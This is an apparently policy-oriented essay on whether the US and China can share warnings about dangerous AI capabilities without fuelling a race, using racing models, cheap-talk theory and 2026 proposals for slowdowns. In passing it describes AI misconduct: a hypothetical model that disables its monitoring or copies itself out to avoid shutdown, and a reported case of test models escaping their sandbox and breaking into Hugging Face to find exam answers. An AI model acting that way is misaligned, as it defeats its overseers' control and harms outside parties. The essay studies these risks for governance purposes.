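A government that hears about a rival's dangerous AI system may want protection from it or one of its own, and its choice could depend on what the system does. A *hazard-revealing crossing* mainly shows a danger to everyone, including the owner, such as a model that switches off the software monitoring it. An *advantage-revealing crossing* mainly shows a power the owner could use against others, such as a model that can locate submarines. If officials could tell the two apart, they could warn rivals about hazards and keep quiet about advantages, and the warnings would give rivals less reason to race.

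### Sharing dangers and keeping advantages

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because both countries wanted to prevent accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

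The online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes the same division for AI. A government would publish its alignment methods, which are ways of making an AI system do what its developers intend, but keep secret whatever makes its models more powerful. If American researchers found a better way to detect a model's deceptive answers, the US government would publish the code, training procedures and tests. China could then make its own models safer without catching up. The proposal would also require disclosure of alignment failures, which is the part closest to a warning. It assumes that government agencies would refuse to do any of this voluntarily, so legislatures would have to force them.

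The argument depends on alignment methods not helping states build stronger models, but some do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers people prefer, makes models both safer and more capable. The essay concedes this and places methods on a spectrum, with monitoring systems and test sets among the safest to publish. For methods that improve both safety and capability, states would remove the details that help capability, or accept a small strategic loss where they couldn't. That concession contradicts the essay's claim that publishing has no strategic downside, though a small loss may still be worth accepting.

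A warning is harder to divide in this way than a method. A state can publish a method without mentioning any particular model, but to warn a rival it has to describe what one of its models did.

### When a rival speeds up

Suppose a rival could get a capability sooner by spending more and testing less. It gains by speeding up if

*v* × Δ*p* > *h* × Δ*r* + *c*.

Here *v* is the value of the capability to the rival, Δ*p* is how much speeding up adds to the rival's chance of getting it, and *c* is the cost of the extra effort. The variable *h* is the shared harm if things go wrong, as the rival would feel it, and Δ*r* is how much speeding up adds to the risk of that harm.

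With invented values of *v* = 10, Δ*p* = 0.2, Δ*r* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.5, the expected gain is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the rival believes *h* is 20, the expected loss is 20 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the rival speeds up. If it believes *h* is 50, the expected loss is 3, so it doesn't. The expected gain and loss are equal when *h* is 30.

News of a hazard raises the rival's estimate of *h* or Δ*r*, and news of an advantage raises its estimate of *v* or Δ*p*. Many warnings do both. For example, a rival that doubts the system is possible might put Δ*p* at 0.1 and *h* at 20. Its expected gain from speeding up is then 1 and its loss 1.5, so it continues at its normal pace. A warning that proves the system possible might raise Δ*p* to 0.2. The rival will then speed up unless the warning also convinces it that *h* is at least 30.

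Fear of a disaster restrains a rival only if the rival thinks its own haste would make the disaster more likely. If it expects the leader to cause one anyway, it might put Δ*r* at 0.01. The loss is then only 1, even with *h* at 50, so the rival speeds up.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, reasoned in much this way in a September blog post, which Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match Liu's own specialist programming within six months to a year, but kept working on AI because other companies' models "would develop all the same". Liu feared losing a career and a few companies controlling most resources, not human extinction, but a government could make the same argument about a larger danger. Liu especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. A state that feels this way about a rival will give *v* a higher value, because having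 the capability also means that the rival doesn't have it alone.

### Four kinds of crossing

| What testers find | Who is in danger | Who gains by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of loss of control | Everyone, starting with the owner | Nobody, from the behaviour itself |
| Help to non-state weapon makers | Every state | Mainly groups without experts of their own |
| Ability to carry out cyber attacks | Anyone with vulnerable software | States that want to spy or sabotage, and criminals |
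| Automated AI research | Everyone if control fails, and the rival even if it doesn't | Any developer with enough chips |

*Loss of control* is the clearest hazard. Suppose testers find that a model copies itself to outside servers when its input shows that they plan to shut it down. No government wants a model that does this. If the behaviour is worth only 1 to the rival, the expected gain from reproducing it is 0.2, which is less than the effort required even if *h* is zero. But the rival may still want the rest of the model.

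A model's ability to help non-state actors make weapons also endangers states more than it benefits them. A large state that wanted a biological weapon could use its own scientists, whereas a terrorist group might depend on the model. Scholars at Tsinghua University treat this as a shared problem. In March they published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security", 2026), after discussing the subject in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One chapter is about whether China and the United States can contain the risk, and another covers disagreements about how serious it is.

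Even when the crossing reveals a danger rather than an advantage, part of the warning can be unsafe to share. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may contain information about making one. A government could report that the model gives such help and name the safeguards that failed, but withhold the test questions.

*Cyber attack* is harder to classify because it can change from one country's advantage to a shared danger. On the day the network-hacking model crosses the threshold, only its owner has it, and the rival mainly has to fear the owner. Months later, other developers and then criminals may have similar models, so both countries are in danger. Officials deciding whether to warn would therefore have to consider who would have the capability six months later.

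Chinese writers have described hacking by AI both as a shared danger and as a national success. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that criminals had used AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities that year. Qing also complained that countries have different rules for reporting software flaws, and said that fragmented information had delayed the response when flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. This part of the essay, which appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, amounts to an argument for sharing warnings.

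Two months earlier, Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026) had celebrated GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws, the highest in the world and ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. This was a single test, and GLM-5.3 did less well on Barry's broader index. But Z.ai published the model's weights, so criminals can download it too.

Under the same condition, defence could also encourage racing. If a rival secures its hospitals and banks, the harm it expects from hacking might fall from 50 to 20. It would be safer but have less to lose by speeding up.

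Danger and advantage are hardest to separate in automated AI research. A model that does the work of AI researchers helps its owner improve every other ability, but that improvement could also become too fast for humans to control. If such a model is worth 40 to the rival instead of 10, the expected gain from speeding up rises to 8, and the rival will hold back only if it estimates *h* to be above 150.

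Companies in both the US and China are working towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap as Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging closer to this capability. By November, Zhipu (Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

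A rival might also respond to such a warning with an attack. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers a state that is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. That state has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but a much stronger one if a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, because waiting could then leave it worse off than a war would. Teams in second place behaved this way in some of the expert games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran.

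Pruet and colleagues add that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. Telling a rival that a model can do a tenth of a laboratory's research is therefore safer than telling it that the model can do nearly all of it. This strengthens the case for a low threshold.

### Chinese officials on loss of control

Chinese leaders' public language about AI has become more alarmed, though outsiders can't observe how much harm those leaders expect from it. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing also argued that such risks cross borders quickly and that no country can manage them alone.

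According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

Xi Jinping has used milder words. Karson and Koh noted that Xi had recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. In his July speech on keeping AI under human control, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". China often makes this complaint about American restrictions, so Xi was asking for both safety and access to technology.

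Qing's essay makes the complaint more directly. It blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and argues that falling trust between major powers has delayed joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. Qing would therefore start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A report on a dangerous unreleased model would be far more sensitive than any of these.

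The AI researcher Zeng Yi made one of the clearest Chinese cases for separating danger from advantage in a conversation that 人民日报 (2026) (the *People's Daily*) published in January. Zeng said that a country might build the first superintelligence without international cooperation, but that making it safe for humanity would require cooperation. Zeng also thought slowing down a little was better than rushing. The *People's Daily* is an official newspaper, but publishing a scientist's views doesn't commit the government to them.

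Public statements are weak evidence of what a government would do after a warning. A country that is behind has a reason to emphasise danger, since a general slowdown would help it catch up. Chinese companies are openly pursuing self-improving AI, which suggests that official fear has not yet outweighed the expected gains, at least for the companies.

American leaders have been less consistent. Trump called concerns about AI safety a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. If only one side takes the shared harm seriously, its warnings may slow down that side alone.

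### What rivals fear from safety cooperation

Even two governments that share a fear of AI may not want to work on it together. Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, identified four reasons for reluctance:

- The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than oneself.
- It could expose secrets about other technology, such as the computer systems that run a country's infrastructure.
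- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then judged how serious these risks were in four areas of technical work.

| Area | Example | A main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could learn about chips and security systems |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States could steer the rules to suit themselves |
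| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing centre for safety research | Partners could misuse it or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Test methods could help improve the rival's models |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that cooperation was easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. This is an expert judgement about joint research more than about messages between governments. But a warning involves both easier and harder work, since agreeing on what to report, to whom and how quickly is part of protocol, while explaining how testers found the danger is part of evaluation.

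Sharing evaluations can be risky because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their reasoning models. A warning that described a similar trick for getting a model to hack would teach the recipient how to improve its own models immediately. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* puts tests near the safe end of its spectrum, which is plausible for a test of honesty but much less so for a test of hacking.

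The recipient of a warning may also have to reveal sensitive information. To find out how badly the network-hacking model could damage its power stations, it might want to describe their control systems to the sender's experts. Few governments would tell a rival that much, so the recipient would probably have to work out the details of its defence alone.

### A channel for incidents only

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has designed a US–China channel that avoids most of these problems by excluding news about capabilities. Karson and Koh described a provisional version before the two governments agreed on their own channel. In that version, participation would be voluntary, and neither side would take on enforceable commitments or gain a one-sided advantage. The governments would exchange technical facts about shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft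 by outsiders and misuse by non-state groups. They would handle attacks attributed to a state through other channels, and would not use this one for intelligence or accusations.

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The network-hacking model would not qualify while it stayed on the laboratory's own servers, and neither would slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

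They prefer civilian hosts because governments tend to cut military contacts in a political crisis. One option is for the State Department to run the American end with technical help from CAISI, while China's foreign ministry works with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Existing lines are too slow for some AI incidents. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, for example, needs 48 hours' notice for a call.

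This design makes acceleration less likely but gives up much of the protection. If Washington waits until a model has attacked something, Beijing loses months it could have spent repairing its networks. Karson and Koh would leave room to widen the channel later, and they want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep it working. Officials could use those exchanges to discuss general dangers, such as what a certain kind of model might do to old hospital software, without reporting that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

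### Failures that reveal strength

A report limited to failures can still reveal how strong a system is, as OpenAI's account of the July break-in at Hugging Face did. Zhong Yan (2026) retold it for *Qiushi*'s website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may slip out of control?"). OpenAI was testing how well its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a stronger unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Researchers had relaxed the safety restrictions to measure the models' full ability, but had not given them direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who runs out of an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers.

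A Chinese reader learns from this that the safeguards failed, that OpenAI has a stronger model in reserve, and that its models can plan and carry out a real attack. The reader may also infer from the hacking skill involved that the models are strong in other areas. Pruet and colleagues observe that abilities such as mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together, so the first developer to cross one threshold will probably be the first to cross many. The inference isn't certain, because they also describe "spiky" AI that is exceptional only in narrow areas, such as hacking.

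A failure reveals more about an AI's abilities when it requires more skill. The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship showed only that a chatbot could be wrong, but breaking out of a secure test environment or deceiving the people in charge of it takes ability. The objection is therefore most serious for the loss-of-control failures that other governments most need to know about.

A warning can reveal less about a developer's advantage if the model is already on sale. Rivals can then measure the model's strength themselves, so they learn mainly about the danger from a report of a newly discovered fault. Governments could also agree in advance how much detail to exchange. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. A similar rule for AI might require governments to describe the behaviour,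 identify the safeguard that failed and provide a way to check for the same fault, without disclosing success rates on difficult tasks.

The recipient must also believe that the danger applies to its own models. Zhong concluded from the break-in that the United States pays too little attention to safety, not that China should catch up with OpenAI. This counts somewhat against the objection, though one commentary doesn't show what Chinese engineers or officials thought. But a government that blames American carelessness may think its own developers can build the same system safely. It would then put Δ*r* close to zero, and could speed up however frightening the report was. A check that its engineers can run on their own models would be more persuasive, because they might find the fault there too.

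## Whether later warnings are believed

If Washington warns Beijing about the network-hacking model this year and about another model next year, Chinese officials will judge the second warning partly by what happened after the first. They may discount it because no attack followed the first warning, because they think the United States benefits from alarming them, or because the new warning is too vague to check.

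### False alarms

Suppose 10 of every 100 new American models could do China serious harm, and Washington warns about 9 of those 10. The value of a warning then depends on how often Washington warns about the 90 harmless models.

| Harmless models that bring a warning | True warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 40% | 9 | 36 | 20% |

Washington catches the same number of dangerous models in both cases, but in the second its warnings about them are mixed in with many false alarms. Governments that set a low threshold in order to warn early face this problem, because more of their warnings will concern models that turn out to be harmless. Grading the warnings would help, because the recipient has less reason to feel misled when nothing more happens if the sender labeled the message "early sign".

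The recipient also has to judge how careful the sender is. Suppose Chinese officials think Washington is equally likely to be the careful sender in the first row or the careless one in the second. They would then give its first warning a 29% chance of being true. If that warning proved false, they would give the next one a 23% chance, and after another false alarm 21%, so the first false alarm would lower their estimate more than the second.

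Research on tornado warnings provides some evidence that people respond less to warnings after false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that US tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Governments may be less prone than households to dismiss warnings after false alarms, since they employ analysts who can study each warning on its merits.

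### Warnings that prevent harm

A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm. The careful sender issues 18 warnings, of which 9 are true. Suppose a dangerous model leads to an attack 80% of the time if nobody prepares, and 20% of the time if the recipient does. Attacks would then follow about 7 of the 18 warnings without preparation and about 2 with it. If the recipient had prepared, an official who simply counted attacks would conclude that about one warning in ten had been justified, when half of them were.

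People still argue over whether the "millennium bug" was a real danger. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the year 2000. Few serious failures followed. Engineers credited the repairs, but many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. Countries such as Italy, which had done much less, also had few failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

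The right test of a warning is to compare those who prepared with those who did not, and officials could plan for this. After a hacking warning, they could leave some decoy computers unpatched and watch whether anyone attacks them.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version because people might use the full one for fake news, spam or impersonation. Newspapers described an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

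OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model can't fully explain the lack of visible harm, because two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy in August. But OpenAI had not predicted a disaster. It had warned that harm was possible and called its approach an experiment. People did later use much stronger models to write spam and propaganda. Sceptics can still point out that Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, now runs the company that withheld Mythos Preview.

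Pushing back a forecast can have a similar effect. In ChinAI, Ding complained that Amodei had expected AI to be smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic had since moved the date to 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that such AI is two years away. But a small error in timing matters little if the models are improving quickly. According to METR's figures, quoted in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models could complete half the time grew from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to about 12 hours.

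### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

In a simple version of the model, the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the sender knows where. The recipient wants to move a matching percentage of its AI budget into defence, so a danger of 40 calls for 40%. The sender would like it to move 10 percentage points more, because money spent on defence isn't spent on catching up.

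1. If the recipient believed whatever number it heard, the sender would always add 10.
2. The recipient would expect this and subtract 10, so the sender would add more.
3. Exact numbers would therefore stop meaning anything, and only a choice between broad messages could survive.

With a difference of 10 points, the sender can be believed if it uses two messages, "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for one above it. The recipient moves 15% of its budget if it hears "low" and 65% if it hears "high", matching the average danger in each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the sender wants 40%, which is halfway between the two responses. It prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 30 and the response to "high" when it is above 30, so it has no reason to lie.

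| Extra defence the sender wants | Most messages that can carry different meanings |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the message carries no information |

Rival governments can still share some information credibly, but less as their interests diverge. They can also believe each other on subjects where their interests coincide. Neither government wants criminals to break into banks, so a rival's advice to repair mail servers first is easier to believe than its advice to slow down.

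In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender sends only one message. Governments that expect to exchange many messages have more reason to be honest, because a lie could make their later messages less believable. But in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel showed that an enemy may tell the truth for a while to earn trust, then use that trust to get away with one valuable lie.

### Suspicion of American motives

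Even a modest suspicion that the sender would warn whatever the truth can reduce belief in a warning as much as many false alarms would. Suppose the recipient puts the chance of this at one in three, and otherwise trusts the sender as much as the careful sender in the first table. A warning then leaves the recipient only about 21% sure of the danger, instead of 50%.

Chinese officials seem to have such suspicions about American proposals. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the *Los Angeles Times* that they naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

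The American delegation had also raised China's "misuse of AI", as Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024), so the Chinese side was hearing accusations along with shared concerns. Despite suspicion, the two governments agreed six months later to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and Sullivan thinks China's sense of urgency has grown since. His remark about a trap also concerned limits, whereas a state can give a warning without asking the recipient to give anything up.

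Americans distrust Chinese statements in much the same way. Chinese officials say they care more about applying AI than about building human-level AI. Sheehan told the *Los Angeles Times* that some people in the American AI world find this so hard to believe that they wonder whether China has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains". A Chinese assurance that no model had crossed a threshold would face the same doubt.

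### Anthropic's warnings as strategy

Anthropic's public warnings are the best-documented recent case of people judging a sender's motives. On 4 June 2026 the company said that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, and called for a way to slow or pause development worldwide. Researchers at Fudan University pointed out that it had filed confidential papers for a share sale three days before this warning and released two stronger models five days after it. They argued that the company's figures on risk also advertised its technical lead. Amodei's June essay partly supports this argument, since he cited Mythos Preview as evidence both of a serious danger and of AI's strategic importance to nations.

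The Fudan researchers also cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, partly to help it design offensive hacking operations. This gives Chinese readers a better reason for distrust than the share sale does, because a company that helps one side attack has little credibility when it advises both sides on restraint.

In his next major call to slow down, on 12 September, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" (*China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). A commentary carried by 虎嗅网 compared the proposed slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser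 planned to have the guest killed, because China would have to join on American terms or take the blame for refusing.

In September, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) again raised the question of timing. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion, and argued that a company that truly wanted a slowdown would act accordingly. The gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct is harder to dismiss than the timing, which is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic has talked about danger since its founding in 2021, and a company that warns so often will sometimes do so near a share sale.

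Western critics have made similar charges from different directions:

- Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", though he supported the September call to slow down.
- David Sacks, a former White House AI official, thinks the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors.
- Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing", as Stan reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026).
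- The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

The last complaint accepts the danger and objects to the company's behaviour, so it gives nobody a reason to ignore the warning itself.

In August, Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic's proposals would restrict the largest developers most, according to 第一财经's *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026) ("On the eve of its IPO push, Anthropic's CEO publicly answers doubts about regulation for the first time"). He cited a Californian law that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. That reply addresses the complaint about small American competitors better than it addresses Beijing's objection to the chip controls. Anthropic had responded to the charge of a gap between words and conduct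 in its June report, arguing that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve little.

Few of these critics denied that the models were powerful. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, told the *Los Angeles Times* that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A country can therefore believe that a capability exists and still reject the sender's advice about it. Believing in the capability is enough for a country to repair its networks, but to join a slowdown it must also trust the sender's motives.

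Some of these suspicions would not apply to an official warning, because a government sells no shares. But Chinese experts quoted by Qi said that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who want to keep going share the aim of containing China. Anyone who believes this will see the same motive in any American message. Sun Chenghao suggested a partial remedy when he told Reuters reporter Laurie Chen that China probably hopes Washington will distinguish AI governance from technological containment. A warning would be easier to believe if it came without a demand and not in the same week as new chip restrictions.

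The Trump administration's scepticism about AI risk might even make its warnings more credible, because an official warning is harder to dismiss as alarmism when it comes from a government that usually plays down the danger. In September, Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, The Straits Times reported.

### Vague claims

The warning "A new American model poses a serious cyber risk" doesn't specify a test, target or date. Nobody can show that it was wrong if nothing happens, or that it referred to a particular attack if one comes. The sender therefore gains no credibility even if the warning was right.

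AI capabilities are also hard to verify, even when a warning is specific. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan writes that inspectors can detect and count missiles and warheads, but nobody can easily discern everything an algorithm can do.

The United States has had trouble with vague alerts at home. In 2002 it introduced a colour-coded scale for the risk of terrorism. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, and people had little idea what to do when it changed. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts that describe the threat where possible and expire on a stated date.

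### Unanswered calls

A warning also fails if the rival does not answer the call. Karson and Koh noted that China did not answer calls on its hotline with the United States after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the Defense Telephone Link unused, though it had not formally suspended it, during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

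These silences are weak evidence about whether Chinese officials would have believed the caller. In all four cases the two countries were already in a dispute, and refusing to talk was a way to show displeasure. A threshold notification could come at a calmer time, and could wait a few days if necessary. But a warning sent during a crisis over Taiwan might go unread, or look like a threat.

### Making warnings more credible

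Every remedy gives the recipient another reason to believe the warning, and most of them tell it more about the sender.

| Remedy | Reason to believe the warning | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test results | The recipient can examine the evidence | The model's strength, and a target for the recipient's developers |
| Outside evaluators | Somebody other than the sender has checked | Access to the model, at least for the evaluators |
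| Stated confidence levels | The recipient can compare forecasts with events | How well the sender understands its own models |
| Retractions | The sender admits mistakes | That a capability was weaker than reported, or that a defence worked |
| Costly signals | A bluffer would not pay the price | Whatever the sender gives up |

Shared test results are most convincing when the recipient can repeat the test. Singer's proposed exchange on testing methods (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) could help each country judge the quality of the other's results.

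A *cryptographic commitment* lets the sender delay releasing its test results. The sender runs the test report through a standard program that produces a short digital fingerprint, and includes only that fingerprint with its warning. The recipient can't reconstruct the report from the fingerprint, but if the sender releases the report a year later, the recipient can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves what the sender recorded at the time, though not that the test was sound, so it adds more credibility to the sender's next warning than to the current one.

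Outside evaluators help only if the recipient trusts them. Beijing has little reason to treat METR or Britain's AISI as neutral. The commentary carried by 虎嗅网 raised the concern that model tests, monitoring of computing power and third-party checks would turn American industry standards into international rules that limit China. Having both governments choose the evaluators would address that concern, but it would give people trusted by Beijing a close look at an unreleased American model.

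*Stated confidence levels* would let a sender warn of attacks that never come without being discredited. If Washington gives a 30% chance of serious attacks within a year and none occur, the outcome is consistent with its forecast. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) offers some experimental support, finding that people followed advice more often and made better decisions when a forecast included a probability. But governments would need many warnings to check one another's accuracy. If a well-calibrated sender gave ten separate warnings at 30%, anywhere from one to five could easily come true.

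Retracting outdated warnings keeps them from accumulating. A retraction is more useful if the sender explains whether the original test was wrong or the repairs worked, since only a wrong test means the warning was a false alarm. The recipient may suspect that the sender is retracting a true warning so that the recipient will relax, so a retraction needs evidence as much as a warning does. An expiry date would avoid some of this suspicion, because the warning would lapse unless the sender renewed it.

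A *costly signal* persuades because a dishonest sender would find it too expensive. It works if

cost to an honest sender ≤ value of being believed < cost to a bluffer.

An honest state can lose part of its lead by revealing that it has a dangerous model, but a bluffer has no model to reveal and loses nothing by pretending. To be believed, the sender therefore needs to give up something that a bluffer could not easily supply. Suppose being believed is worth 5 to the sender, and it hands over a list of forty unknown flaws in mail software. The loss might be 2 for a state whose model found the flaws easily, because its spies can no longer use them, and 8 for a state that had to pay human experts to find them. Only the first state would send the list, and the recipient could confirm the flaws within days. An intelligence agency that had already collected many such flaws could still fake the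 signal.

Outsiders may also refuse to accept a company's financial losses as proof that it is sincere. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use and lost government business, which it said could reduce its revenue that year by billions of dollars. The researchers at Fudan University saw the dispute as part of the company's branding. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) gave the company more credit for taking stands at substantial cost, but still called its safety culture inadequate.

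Software flaws are unusually good evidence because the recipient can check them and use them for defence. A government that wants to prove its model can automate AI research has no equally safe sample to share, since the most convincing evidence would be the research itself. To be believed, it would have to give up something else, such as revenue from the model or, by pausing development, time.

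## Attaching a conditional pause, and the leader's reason to hide a crossing

A warning is easier to believe if the state sending it also stops its own AI development. Stopping may also remove part of the recipient's reason to race. Under a *conditional pause*, a state promises to stop developing more capable AI at a stated threshold if its rivals verifiably stop too.

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American laboratory has built the network-hacking model. Washington also offers to stop American laboratories from training anything stronger, as long as inspectors confirm that Chinese laboratories have stopped too. Beijing still learns that it is behind, but if it accepts, it falls no further behind, and its developers can spend the time on safety and repairs. However, admitting a crossing now halts American progress, so American officials have a stronger reason to hide one than they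 would with an ordinary warning.

### Proposals made in 2026

Several well-known 2026 proposals contain parts of this idea. Anthropic's statement of 4 June included the condition, which Fudan University summarized as well-funded laboratories in several countries stopping at the same time and on the same terms, subject to effective verification. Both the United States and China would therefore have to take part.

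An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in late July, a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

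Accounts differ on the letter's date and signers. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the first count on 28 July, and the letter's own page soon listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. IFP, an American think tank, also dates the letter to July but counts over 1,300 employees. Fudenberg and Koh write of more than 1,300 "computer scientists" and place the letter after Amodei's September essay. News outlets covered the letter in July, so that date is right, and the total probably passed 1,300 as more people signed. The signers also included executives, such as Amodei.

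The September essay is more specific about who would do what. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
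- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so pacing is a slowdown rather than a pause. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study models that deceive and attack, which 2023's models were too weak to do.

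Plan A, published in July, is the most detailed of these proposals. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), AI Futures Project called for a "verified slowdown". In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises it, they reach an agreement in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and open their research to scrutiny.

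Plan A comes closest to a conditional pause because it sets a capability level at which both countries stop. It relies more on audits than on a message from whichever country reaches that level first. IFP has a smaller proposal that would fit the new US–China channel. It recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify restraint.

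### Critics of a slowdown

Many industry leaders supported Amodei's essay, but neither government took it up. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

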